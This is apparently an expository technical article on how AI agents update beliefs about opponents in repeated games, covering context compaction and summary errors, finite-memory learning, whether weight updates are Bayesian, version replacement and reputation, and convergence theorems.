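Harnesses often give an agent both a summary and the last few rounds word for word, which can lead it to count those rounds twice, an error that neither would cause alone. Suppose the summary gives a belief of 0.82 after all ten rounds, and the last three moves (cooperate, cooperate, defect) are still visible below it. The correct belief is 0.82, because the summary already accounts for those moves. An agent that treats 0.82 as its prior and the visible rounds as new evidence multiplies odds of 4.41 by 0.65 and ends at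 0.74. If the last three moves had all been cooperations and the summary still gave 0.82, the agent would end at 0.96.

Some current designs leave room for counting the same evidence twice. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trains agents to summarise their own history. The model writes the summary from the whole history, and the harness also keeps the latest interaction in full, so that interaction can appear in both. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies that the summary covers only what came before the turns it keeps. Neither group tested whether its agents count anything twice.

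The simplest way to avoid counting a round twice is to state in the summary what it covers. An agent that reads "eight cooperations and two defections, up to and including round ten" can see that round ten is already counted.

### The best use of a very small memory

Suppose the agent has room for only a handful of different summaries. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out the best use of such a memory in *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970). Their agent sees an endless series of independent observations and must say which of two hypotheses is true, but its memory can be in only m states. If the hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the lowest long-run error rate it can approach is

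1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

where γ is the largest likelihood ratio that any observation can have, divided by the smallest. In the running example γ is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so the limit is 1/(1 + 3^(m−1)):

| Memory states | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.2% |

A Bayesian with a perfect record of ten rounds picks the wrong type 6.2% of the time. A four-state memory used over many rounds can have a lower error rate.

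An agent with two memory states can remember the opponent's last move and guess "reliable" after a cooperation and "coin-flipper" after a defection. This guess is wrong 30% of the time on average (10% with a reliable opponent and 50% with a coin-flipper). The error rate falls to 25% if the agent still switches to "coin-flipper" after every defection but switches back after a cooperation with probability only 1/3. Ignoring most cooperations makes the memory more accurate because each one is weak evidence that the opponent is reliable.

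With three states, call them low, middle and high, a nearly optimal rule works like this:

- In the middle state, the agent moves to high after a cooperation and to low after a defection.
- In the high state, it moves back to the middle after a defection with probability 9%, and otherwise ignores it.
- In the low state, it moves back after a cooperation with probability 1%, and otherwise ignores it.

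In the long run, an agent in the low, middle or high state should assign probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to the opponent being reliable. Those beliefs are correct given the state, yet the agent seems to have made up its mind. Suppose two copies are both in the middle state, and one sees a cooperation and then a defection while the other sees the same moves in reverse. They would agree if they had full records, but when each remembers only its state, the copy that saw the cooperation first almost always ends in the high state and the other in the low state. They may then disagree for a long time while watching the same opponent.

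This behaviour, which looks like confirmation bias (the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes), is the agent's only way to store strong evidence. If the high state were easy to leave, a reliable opponent's occasional defections would keep pushing the agent out of it, and being in that state would be much weaker evidence that the opponent is reliable. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), Andrea Wilson studies an agent that must decide when its observations stop at a random time. She treats the best rule as an equilibrium among separate selves, one in charge of each memory state, and derives from it both confirmation bias and the polarisation of people who see the same evidence. An observer who sees an agent ignore a defection therefore needs to know how much the agent can store before concluding that it reasons badly.

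Language-model agents are rarely so short of space. The two counts for a thousand rounds take about 19 bits, which fits in a few words of text. But if the summariser records only a verdict, such as "seems reliable", "unclear" or "seems unreliable", the agent has a three-state memory of its opponent, however long the rest of the summary is.

### What triggers compaction, and how much survives

In the agent systems of 2026, a language model usually writes the summary, and nobody checks it against either condition for sufficiency. Compaction usually starts when the context reaches a certain length. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) puts the typical threshold at 70–90% of the context window. Li and colleagues gave their agents 64,000 or 80,000 tokens and started compaction when fewer than 10,240 remained. Some systems start much sooner. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026)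 reports that Anthropic recommends compaction at 5,000–20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000–100,000 for more complex ones. They do so because models often get less accurate as the context grows, even when everything relevant is still in it. A full record in the window is therefore not always ideal, although the theory assumes it is.

Summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they replace. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four models summarise histories of different lengths. As the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only threefold, from 981 to 3,015. Asking for a "very detailed" summary rather than a "concise" one made little difference. A summary's length is a poor measure of what it preserves, because in some tasks two counts can replace a very long log,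 though few real tasks compress that well.

The summaries also varied when Cim and colleagues repeated each compaction ten times with the same history and prompt. For gpt-oss-120B, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% of the mean at 4,000 tokens of input and 69% at 96,000, and the summaries became less similar in content as the input grew. In a game tree, this variation would be a chance move, because two runs with identical records can end up in different information sets. Cim and colleagues propose dividing the history into blocks and summarising them in parallel. Each model call reads everything up to its block but summarises only that block, so the operator can control the total length through the number of blocks.

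*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compared a full record, a recent window and a summary on the same tasks from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, and OfficeBench, where they work with documents, spreadsheets and email. Each cell below gives the average success rate, then the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | Full record | Recent window only | Summary | Summary after filtering |
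|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% / 79% | 53% / 45% | 77% / 64% | 82% / 73% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85% / 74% | 63% / 45% | 75% / 55% | 78% / 63% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% / 76% | 62% / 55% | 79% / 68% | 80% / 74% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82% / 73% | 69% / 56% | 84% / 75% | 83% / 77% |

A summary was much better than a recent window alone, and the gap was widest on hard tasks. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 70% of the time with the full record, 57% with a summary and 19% with a window. On OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 did slightly better with a summary than with the full record, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. These figures probably overstate the harm from replacing the full record in ordinary use, because Min and Chen set the limit at only 4,096 tokens for AppWorld and 2,048 for OfficeBench so that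 compaction would happen within each task.

### Plans that become facts

The filter in the last column of the table removes content the summariser made up. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include instructions to give decisions or next steps as well as facts. The summariser therefore has to reason about the task, and the agent later reads that reasoning alongside real observations and cannot tell the two apart.

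Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries in 667 summaries from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, to see how many of the entries had a source. They counted an entry as supported if its content came from the environment's output or from the previous summary.

| Part of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
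| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

The labels came from a model called Jev, which tended to miss real sources, so the true shares are probably lower. Most of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in one summary did not appear in the next, but the summariser wrote about four new ones each time.

In one task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The agent should have marked meditation as "no", but the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. It made this mistake in two of three runs.

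Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action responsible. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. The environment's output supported four of those entries, contradicted three, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22. The runs came from just ten task scenarios, and language models did the tracing under a written protocol, so the exact proportion is not very reliable.

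Once an agent's own inference is stored in a summary, the agent can mistake it for a new observation. This error is related to double counting, because the inference adds nothing to the evidence behind it. If the entry is false, the error is also a case of Battigalli and Generoso's information distortion.

After the original summariser writes its summary, the filter searches the environment's output for passages that might support each entry, and Jev estimates the probability that each entry has a source. The harness then deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Filtering removed 13–21% of entries and raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. When the summarising model judged its own entries instead, the results were worse than with no filter in three of the four settings.

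Entries supported by a source were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%), so most of what the filter deletes is correct. Deleting it did little harm in these experiments because the user's instruction always stayed in view and the agent could work out its next step again. Min and Chen did not test conversations in which the user adds instructions along the way. The filter might also delete an agent's correct view of its opponent, since "this opponent copies my last move" is an interpretation that does not appear in any single output.

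### Training the summariser

The choice of summariser can noticeably affect how many tasks an agent solves. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of tasks with the weakest summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with the best summariser.

Li and colleagues train the same model to do the task and to write the summaries, using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they lead to reward. Every part of a run, including the summaries, gets the same reward, based on whether the agent solved the task. With this training, GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points higher than the same model using compaction without the training. Part of the gain presumably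 comes from the model getting better at the tasks themselves rather than at summarizing. A bad summary also gets the same reward as a good one if the agent solves the task despite it.

Jiang and colleagues add a more direct training signal. After each compaction, the agent continues from the summary, and the same model with the full history then scores every token of that continuation. Training penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. This trains the agent both to write summaries that keep the divergence low and to act after compaction as it would have with the full history. For Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 32,000 tokens, this method beat training on task success alone by 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, and by 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

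Among these methods, Jiang and colleagues' penalty is the closest to a test of approximate sufficiency. However, it compares behaviour, and two agents can behave alike while holding different beliefs. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects whatever it believes about its opponent, so a summary with no information about the opponent would score perfectly. The agent would then lack information it needed if the next task depended on trusting that opponent. The method also uses the behaviour of the model with the full history as the standard. If that model misinterprets the record, the training rewards summaries that reproduce the error.

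### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A summariser must select what to keep before it is clear what the agent will need later. Chen and colleagues therefore test the summary against the agent's next few steps before using it. In their system, the agent takes these steps from the original context while another model call writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary preserves the agent's intentions and the facts that those steps relied on. If not, the system corrects the summary before the agent switches to it.

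This works only if errors show up quickly. On the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, 97% of errors first appeared in the agent's next step, and the system could observe about two steps on average. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% appeared in the next step and 88% within three, and the system could observe 3.7 steps on average. Compared with ordinary compaction, the method raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut total running time by up to 39.7%, partly because the agent no longer had to wait.

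Omissions from a summary may do more harm in repeated games. If the summary drops a defection from round three, the agent may behave normally for many rounds, until it has to decide whether to trust the opponent with something valuable. A check of only the next few steps would miss the problem.

Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of compaction failures to omissions, such as a summary that dropped the correct candidate from a list of three names. Min and Chen mostly blame entries that should not have been included. The studies differ in their tasks, models and counting methods. Tracing a failed action back to an entry in the summary easily finds harmful additions but can miss omissions, which leave no entry to find. The remedies also conflict, since Chen and colleagues try to preserve the agent's plans and Min and Chen's filter deletes many of them. A summary that labeled plans as plans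 might serve both purposes, but neither study tests one.

### Removing text by its place in the work

Semenov and Dorofeev have the agent label its work as it goes, instead of using a separate summariser. The agent divides its work into exploratory episodes, which gather information, and action episodes, which change something. For each action episode, it also lists the explorations that episode relied on. When the context exceeds its limit, a fixed procedure deletes material from finished action episodes, oldest first, and from explorations only when no action episodes are left. It never deletes an exploration while an action that depends on it remains, and it never deletes the user's messages.

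The agent drops its record of past actions first because their effects persist in the environment. If it forgets that it edited a file, it can open the file to check. In terms of Ritzberger's conditions, the agent gives up memory of its actions before memory of what it knew. This order makes sense for programming but could be a bad one in a game, where a defection leaves no record for the agent to check. Against an opponent that copies its last move, the agent needs to remember that move to predict the opponent's next one.

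Semenov and Dorofeev report that one session completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. A single session is weak evidence, and if an exploration is labelled wrongly, the procedure may remove it while the agent still needs it. The method also still relies on some model-written summaries. The agent writes a short description of each exploration when it finishes, and an error in that description can remain after the material it describes is gone.

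### Task success and preserved beliefs

These studies measure whether agents finish their tasks, how reliably they do so, and how much time and how many tokens they use. None of them measures an agent's probability estimate both before and after compaction. Cim and colleagues come fairly close by asking their agents questions about documents and conversations, but they ask each question right after its text, so a correct answer reveals little about what information an old summary kept.

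Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether a summary can replace the full record of a repeated game. They would ask a model how likely each type of opponent is, first with the full record and then with only its summary, and compare the answers. They could also show the model one more round in each case, to check whether the summary is enough for the next update too.

Even when a summary is accurate, the histories that fit it can call for very different beliefs. "The opponent mostly cooperates, with occasional defections" is a fair description of seven, eight or nine cooperations in ten rounds. The correct probability that the opponent is reliable is 0.33 after seven cooperations, 0.82 after eight and 0.98 after nine.

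## Is a change of weights between interactions a Bayesian update?

A change of weights is usually not a Bayesian update. Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers a loss or raises a reward, and the loss or reward need not contain any information about the world. But training over many interactions can produce an agent that updates correctly within each one, and a common kind of reward training has the same formula as Bayes' rule. The agent's opponents seldom see the training, so they have to allow for the chance that they now face a different agent.

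### Conditioning and gradient steps

Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give the evidence different probabilities, and learning the same fact twice has no further effect. A gradient step instead changes the weights to reduce a loss that scores the model's outputs on a batch of examples. The new weights are the old ones minus a step size η times the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The developer chooses the loss and the step size, and nothing in the rule prevents changes to the model's behaviour on text outside the batch.

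Unlike a Bayesian update, gradient descent can give different results when the same observations arrive in a different order, even in a model with a single weight w. Suppose the model predicts cooperation with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and starts at w = 0, where the prediction is 0.5. With the log loss and a step size of 1, a cooperation followed by a defection moves w to 0.5 and then to −0.12, which gives a prediction of 0.47. The same two moves in reverse order give a prediction of 0.53, because the later move counts for more. A Bayesian in the running example would have a belief of 0.26 after either order.

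Gradient descent can still approximate Bayesian inference about the weights. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) derives gradient descent as an approximate update of a bell curve over possible weights. Training moves the curve's centre but leaves its width fixed, so the curve doesn't reflect growing confidence. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) keeps the step size constant, so that the weights keep fluctuating, and tunes the process to bring their long-run distribution close to the Bayesian posterior. Both results concern which weights fit the training data, so they don't show that an update to a deployed model's weights is a Bayesian update of a belief about its current opponent.

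Reward can change an agent's behaviour without any new fact about the world. Suppose an agent has seen its opponent cooperate in eight of ten rounds, correctly assigns a probability of 0.82 to the opponent being reliable, and defects because defection pays more. Its developer then rewards cooperation, because customers dislike agents that defect. After training, the agent may cooperate given the same record and the same belief. The developer could also reward it for stating a probability of 0.99. Both rewards give information about what the developer wants, but not about the opponent.

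### Training that produces a Bayesian

Meta-learning trains a system on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give a general form of the earlier argument that training on records from reliable opponents and coin-flippers leads to Bayesian forecasts. If each training episode draws a hidden type θ with probability P(θ), and the type then generates a record τ, the predictor with the lowest average log loss gives each record the probability

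π*(τ) = Σ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over all types. The weights supply the prior and stay fixed during an episode, while the agent does the conditioning in its memory as it reads the record.

Over a whole interaction, this predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true type by at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits. If half of the training opponents were reliable, the excess with a reliable opponent is at most one bit, however long the interaction lasts. For a type that made up one in a thousand training opponents, the limit is about ten bits. There is no limit for a type that never appeared, but Ortega and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the true type is always among those in training.

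*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on small networks with a memory. The networks were trained on ten prediction tasks and four tasks that involved repeatedly choosing between two options with unknown rewards. Each episode had 20 steps, and every task had a known Bayesian solution. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian agents. The researchers also learned a mapping between the internal states of the Bayesian agents and those of the networks, and the mapped states produced similar outputs. This suggests that the networks did a similar computation, at least in tasks this simple.

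However, training doesn't have to lead to Bayesian behaviour. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training objective and produced agents that were sensitive to risk, or that acted differently when they recognised that they lacked knowledge.

### Learning against varied opponents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players. A simple player cooperated with a randomly drawn probability in the first round, and after that with a probability drawn for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

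Agents with this training learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told them who the opponent was, or removed the simple players, they ended up defecting instead. Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation through three further experiments:

1. An agent trained only against the simple players learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. The researchers froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means that it made cooperation the other's best reply while keeping the larger share of the payoff.
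3. Two extorting agents then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and the changes in their weights reinforced this between games.

The adaptation in the first step resembles Bayesian updating. In the second step, the new agent learned, through weight changes, to exploit an opponent that adapts, which is a change of strategy, not a more accurate belief about a fixed opponent. The experiments used small networks and a single game, so they don't show that large language models would learn to cooperate in the same way.

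### Reward training as Bayesian inference

A model that maximises reward alone ends up producing only its highest-scoring outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Developers commonly prevent it with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. Training then maximises

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

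where r(x) is the reward for output x, KL is the divergence between the new model and the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole sequences of an agent's states. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), and since Z doesn't depend on the new model, the objective is highest when π = π*.

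Suppose the original model cooperates 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. With a penalty weight of β = 1, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e ≈ 2.72, which raises cooperation to 54%. With β = 5, cooperation rises only to 34%, and with no penalty it rises to 100%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with a strong penalty as a modest update in this sense.

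The formula updates the probabilities of the model's own outputs. Its evidence is the assumption that an output is optimal for the reward, so the update makes the model in the example cooperate more often but gives it no information about whether its opponent is reliable. Training again with the same reward can also change the probabilities further, which conditioning on the same fact twice wouldn't do. Cooperation rises from 54% to 76% if the developer measures the second penalty from the already trained model, but stays at 54% if the penalty still refers to the original model.

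When the requirement is absolute, such as never using a banned word, the target is exactly the original model's output distribution conditioned on the word's absence. An operator can sample from this distribution without changing any weights, by discarding every output that contains the word and trying again.

Ordinary reward training only approximates its target distribution, which the network may not even be able to represent. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't explain some regularities in reward training and gives little guidance on choosing the training settings.

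### Order effects

In the ideal formula, a developer who trains on two rewards in turn gets the same model in either order, because the exponents add. Actual gradient steps don't have this property. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the leading term of the difference. After one small step on each of two data sources A and B,

(weights after A then B) − (weights after B then A) ≈ η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

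where g is the gradient of the loss on a source at the starting weights, and H is the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. In the one-weight example, g is −0.5 for a cooperation and 0.5 for a defection, and H is 0.25 for both. The formula gives −0.25, and the actual difference is about −0.245.

Given two trained models and the two data sources, Sweeney could tell which model had seen which source first in 92% of cases, across four language models. The trace fades with further training, but order can remain detectable in other ways. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, each about people under invented names. A linear probe on the model's internal activity could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes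 through all six sets mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%. This doesn't show that the model relies more on recent facts.

The order of the data can also affect a model's abilities. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that one ordering improved accuracy on one kind of grammar question by about 9 percentage points on average, though the largest model gained nothing.

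A Bayesian who believes the world may have changed should give more weight to recent evidence. The order effects of training don't depend on such a belief, so they would occur even if every example came from the same unchanging opponent.

### Forgotten skills and changed goals

When a Bayesian learns something about an opponent, its beliefs about unrelated subjects such as chemistry don't change. But training a model on a new task can severely damage its earlier skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills. The divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted the amount of forgetting, accounting for 96% of the variation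 in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

In the image experiment, several answers counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This training most resembles conditioning. If closeness is measured by the divergence in Korbak and colleagues' penalty, the always-correct model closest to the original is the original conditioned on being correct.

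Researchers disagree about why models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, attribute it to training on the model's own outputs rather than to the penalty. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) points to the internal circuits that reinforcement learning leaves intact and suggests that divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

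*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) questions whether supervised fine-tuning has to cause much forgetting. In a tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate (the step size) and smaller batches lowered performance on the task by 1 percentage point but preserved 9 more points of earlier ability. Poor settings are unlikely to explain every earlier result, since Shenfeld and colleagues also compared dozens of settings. But the same data can cause a lot of forgetting or very little, depending on settings that have no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

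Some apparent forgetting may be a changed prior. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises work by Kotha and co-authors, who argue that fine-tuning skews a model's guess about which task it faces rather than erasing the skill. If so, a clearer prompt might bring the skill back.

Training can also change an agent's goals, whereas a Bayesian update changes only its beliefs. If an agent starts cooperating after a weight update, it may expect better behaviour from others or may value cooperation more. Its opponent can't always tell which from its moves, but the two changes can lead to different behaviour once the payoffs change.

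### When the opponent may have been replaced

Suppose the opponent in the running example may receive new weights between meetings. The agent ends a meeting with belief p that the opponent is reliable. With chance h, a fresh draw from a population in which a share p₀ is reliable replaces the opponent before the next meeting. The agent's belief at the start of that meeting should be

(1 − h) × p + h × p₀

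With p = 0.95, h = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.5, this is 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86. The probability falls even though the agent has forgotten nothing, because the opponent's weights may have changed since the agent gathered its evidence.

This limits how much trust can build up. Even an agent that was certain at the end of one meeting starts the next with a belief of at most 1 − h + h × p₀.

| Chance of replacement | A belief of 0.95 becomes | Highest belief at the start of a meeting | That belief after one defection |
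|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| 5% | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| 20% | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.643 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.375 |

If each meeting lasts one round and the chance of replacement is 20%, a long run of unbroken cooperation raises the belief to only about 0.81 before each meeting and 0.88 after it. Without replacement, ten cooperations raise it to 0.997.

*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives such a limit for evidence from a source that may switch between two states. If the source switches with chance H at each step, the log odds carried forward cannot exceed log((1 − H)/H). In the example, half of all replacements are of the same type as before, so H is 0.1 and the limit is odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. In the paper's experiments, people adjusted to different switching rates, though imperfectly.

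The possibility of replacement also gives a reliable agent a continuing reason to behave well. When the other player's trust is at 0.997, one defection lowers it only to 0.986, so an occasional defection does the agent little harm. At 0.9, one defection lowers it to 0.64. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models the same effect in a market where newcomers compete to inherit the reputations of departing firms. Customers can't observe a firm's effort, so competent firms work hard to distinguish themselves from inept ones.

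Replacement also prevents distrust from becoming permanent. In the example, belief at the start of a meeting never falls below h × p₀ = 0.1, however bad the record. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) study a long-lived player who may be replaced without others knowing. If the player is patient enough, replacement rare enough and the range of possible types rich enough, then after any history that can occur in equilibrium, the player's guaranteed equilibrium payoff is close to what it could get by publicly committing to a strategy in advance.

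### What a version number reveals

If the developer announces every replacement, the other player no longer has to average over whether one occurred. A belief of 0.95 stays at 0.95 if no replacement is announced and returns to 0.5 if one is. The average is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, but evidence about a single version can now accumulate without limit.

A new version usually shares most of its training with the old one, so it is rarely a fresh draw. If 70% of updates leave the relevant behaviour unchanged and the other 30% amount to a fresh draw, a belief of 0.95 should fall to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815 after an announcement. A version number can also change when the behaviour doesn't, or stay the same when the operator alters the agent's instructions.

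The timing of a new name may also be informative. *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) describes a market where firms with poor records leave and some return under new names. In equilibrium, newcomers have the lowest reputation of any active firm. Suppose developers rename 40% of coin-flippers and 10% of reliable agents without changing the agents themselves. A new name then lowers the probability that an agent is reliable from 0.5 to 0.2, and an unchanged name raises it to 0.6.

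### Promises and threats across an update

Prediction only requires knowing whether the updated agent will act as the old one did. Promises and threats also depend on who gains or loses from the updated agent's actions.

One answer is that the developer is the player and the versions are its moves. If an old version breaks a promise, other agents can punish the developer by punishing the version's successor. The developer therefore has a reason to make new versions keep old promises.

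If each version is instead a separate player with its own goals, an old version's promise about its successor is only a prediction. Punishing the successor won't deter the old version unless it cares what happens after the update. Suppose an agent threatens to punish a defection by defecting in the next ten meetings, but it has a 20% chance of being replaced before each one, and no successor would carry out the threat. The other player should then expect about 3.6 punishments instead of ten, and might decide to defect and wait for the update.

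Versions that share the same goals are an intermediate case, like the team of selves described earlier. A successor may want to keep a promise its predecessor made, but it can do so only if it knows about the promise. New weights usually contain no trace of a particular conversation, so the operator has to record the promise where the new version will read it.

Control over the weights can also make a threat more credible. A developer could train an agent to punish defection even when punishing does the agent more harm than good, and then let others verify that the weights haven't changed. But the commitment lasts only until the developer changes the weights. A developer that has already benefited from a promise could retrain the agent before the agent has to keep it.

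An operator can also restore an old version, so the other player should keep a separate belief about each version. If it can confirm that the version it trusted at 0.95 is back, it can return to that belief at once.

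## Do agents with limited memory learn to predict each other?

Agents can learn to predict each other if they keep the full record of the game, even if their own strategies use very little of it. If an agent keeps losing its evidence, its forecasts often stay wrong by a roughly constant amount, however long the game lasts. The standard convergence theorems, including a recent one about language models, allow strategies with a short memory but assume that the learner keeps the full record.

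### When Bayesian players converge

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and starts with a prior over the strategies its opponent might use. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply to its beliefs. A strategy here is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play, so even an opponent that learns during the game has one fixed strategy.

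Let μ be the true probabilities of every possible course of play, given the strategies the players actually use. Let Pᵢ be the probabilities that player i assigned before the first round. The theorem requires a grain of truth:

if Pᵢ(E) = 0, then μ(E) = 0, for every event E

This means the player's prior doesn't rule out anything that can happen. A prior that gives the opponent's true strategy any positive probability meets this condition.

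Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a round T after which

|Pᵢ(E | hₜ) − μ(E | hₜ)| ≤ ε for every future event E

where hₜ is the full record before round t. From some round on, play also stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

The events include long-run ones, so the prior must do more than allow every finite record. Suppose the opponent in the running example cooperates 70% of the time. The agent is certain that the rate is either 90% or 50%, so its prior lacks a grain of truth. Each round lowers the log odds of the reliable type by 0.07 on average, and the agent becomes convinced that it faces a coin-flipper. From then on it forecasts cooperation with probability 0.5, even though it remembers everything and applies Bayes' rule correctly.

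### Why forecasts merge with the truth

The proof relies on a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins known as merging of opinions. It uses the ratio of the probability that the player gave to the record so far to the record's true probability. Each round multiplies this ratio by the player's forecast of the move that occurred, divided by that move's true probability. The ratio is never negative and cannot rise on average, so it settles down. A grain of truth ensures that it doesn't settle at zero. Once the ratio is nearly constant, the multipliers must be close to 1, so the forecasts are close to the true probabilities.

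If the opponent in the running example is reliable, the ratio starts at 1, is 0.61 after eight cooperations in ten rounds, and eventually approaches 0.5, the prior probability of the reliable type.

The prior also limits a player's total forecasting error. By the same bound that applied to meta-learning, a player that gave the true strategy a probability of one in a thousand has a total log loss at most about ten bits higher than if it had known the strategy from the start. Each forecast that is off by ten percentage points or more adds at least 0.029 bits to this excess on average. The expected number of such forecasts is therefore at most about 345, even in an infinite game.

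Accurate forecasts lead to equilibrium because each player chooses a best reply to a nearly correct prediction. The players may still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. For instance, an agent might cooperate because it believes one defection would make its opponent defect forever, when the opponent would actually forgive it. As long as the agent never defects, play looks the same as in an equilibrium where the threat is real.

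### Best replies that the opponent had ruled out

A grain of truth is harder to have than it seems. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player's best reply is a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this by proving that for a large class of games no beliefs can meet three conditions at once:

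- **Learnability:** the players would learn to predict the play of any strategies in a given set.
- **Consistency:** the set contains a strategy for each player that remains a near-best reply to its beliefs as play unfolds.
- **Diversity:** for any deterministic strategy one player might use, the other player's set includes one that almost always matches its moves, and one that almost always does the opposite.

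Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Suppose Alice wins when the coins match, and she uses a deterministic strategy from the set. Diversity implies that Bob's set contains a strategy that shows the opposite side in almost every round. Learnability implies that Alice would come to predict Bob's moves if he used it. She would then want to match them, so her own strategy would no longer be a best reply. The same argument applies to every deterministic strategy she could choose. Randomising doesn't help, because it is worthwhile only if all the moves she mixes are nearly best replies.

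Two copies of one agent can have a similar problem. If each copy considers only opponents simpler than itself, it rules out the other copy, so neither copy's prior contains a grain of truth.

### Learning only what a rational opponent would do

Bob benefits from outwitting Alice in matching pennies, but in other games an opponent that outwits an agent also hurts itself. Suppose two players score only when they choose different sides of a coin. If the agent always chooses heads and its opponent copies it, both score zero. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the agent doesn't need to be able to learn to predict such play, because an opponent that was learning and optimising wouldn't do this. Players need to predict only the path of play that their own near-optimal strategies create. Norman proves that if they do, play eventually comes close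 to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

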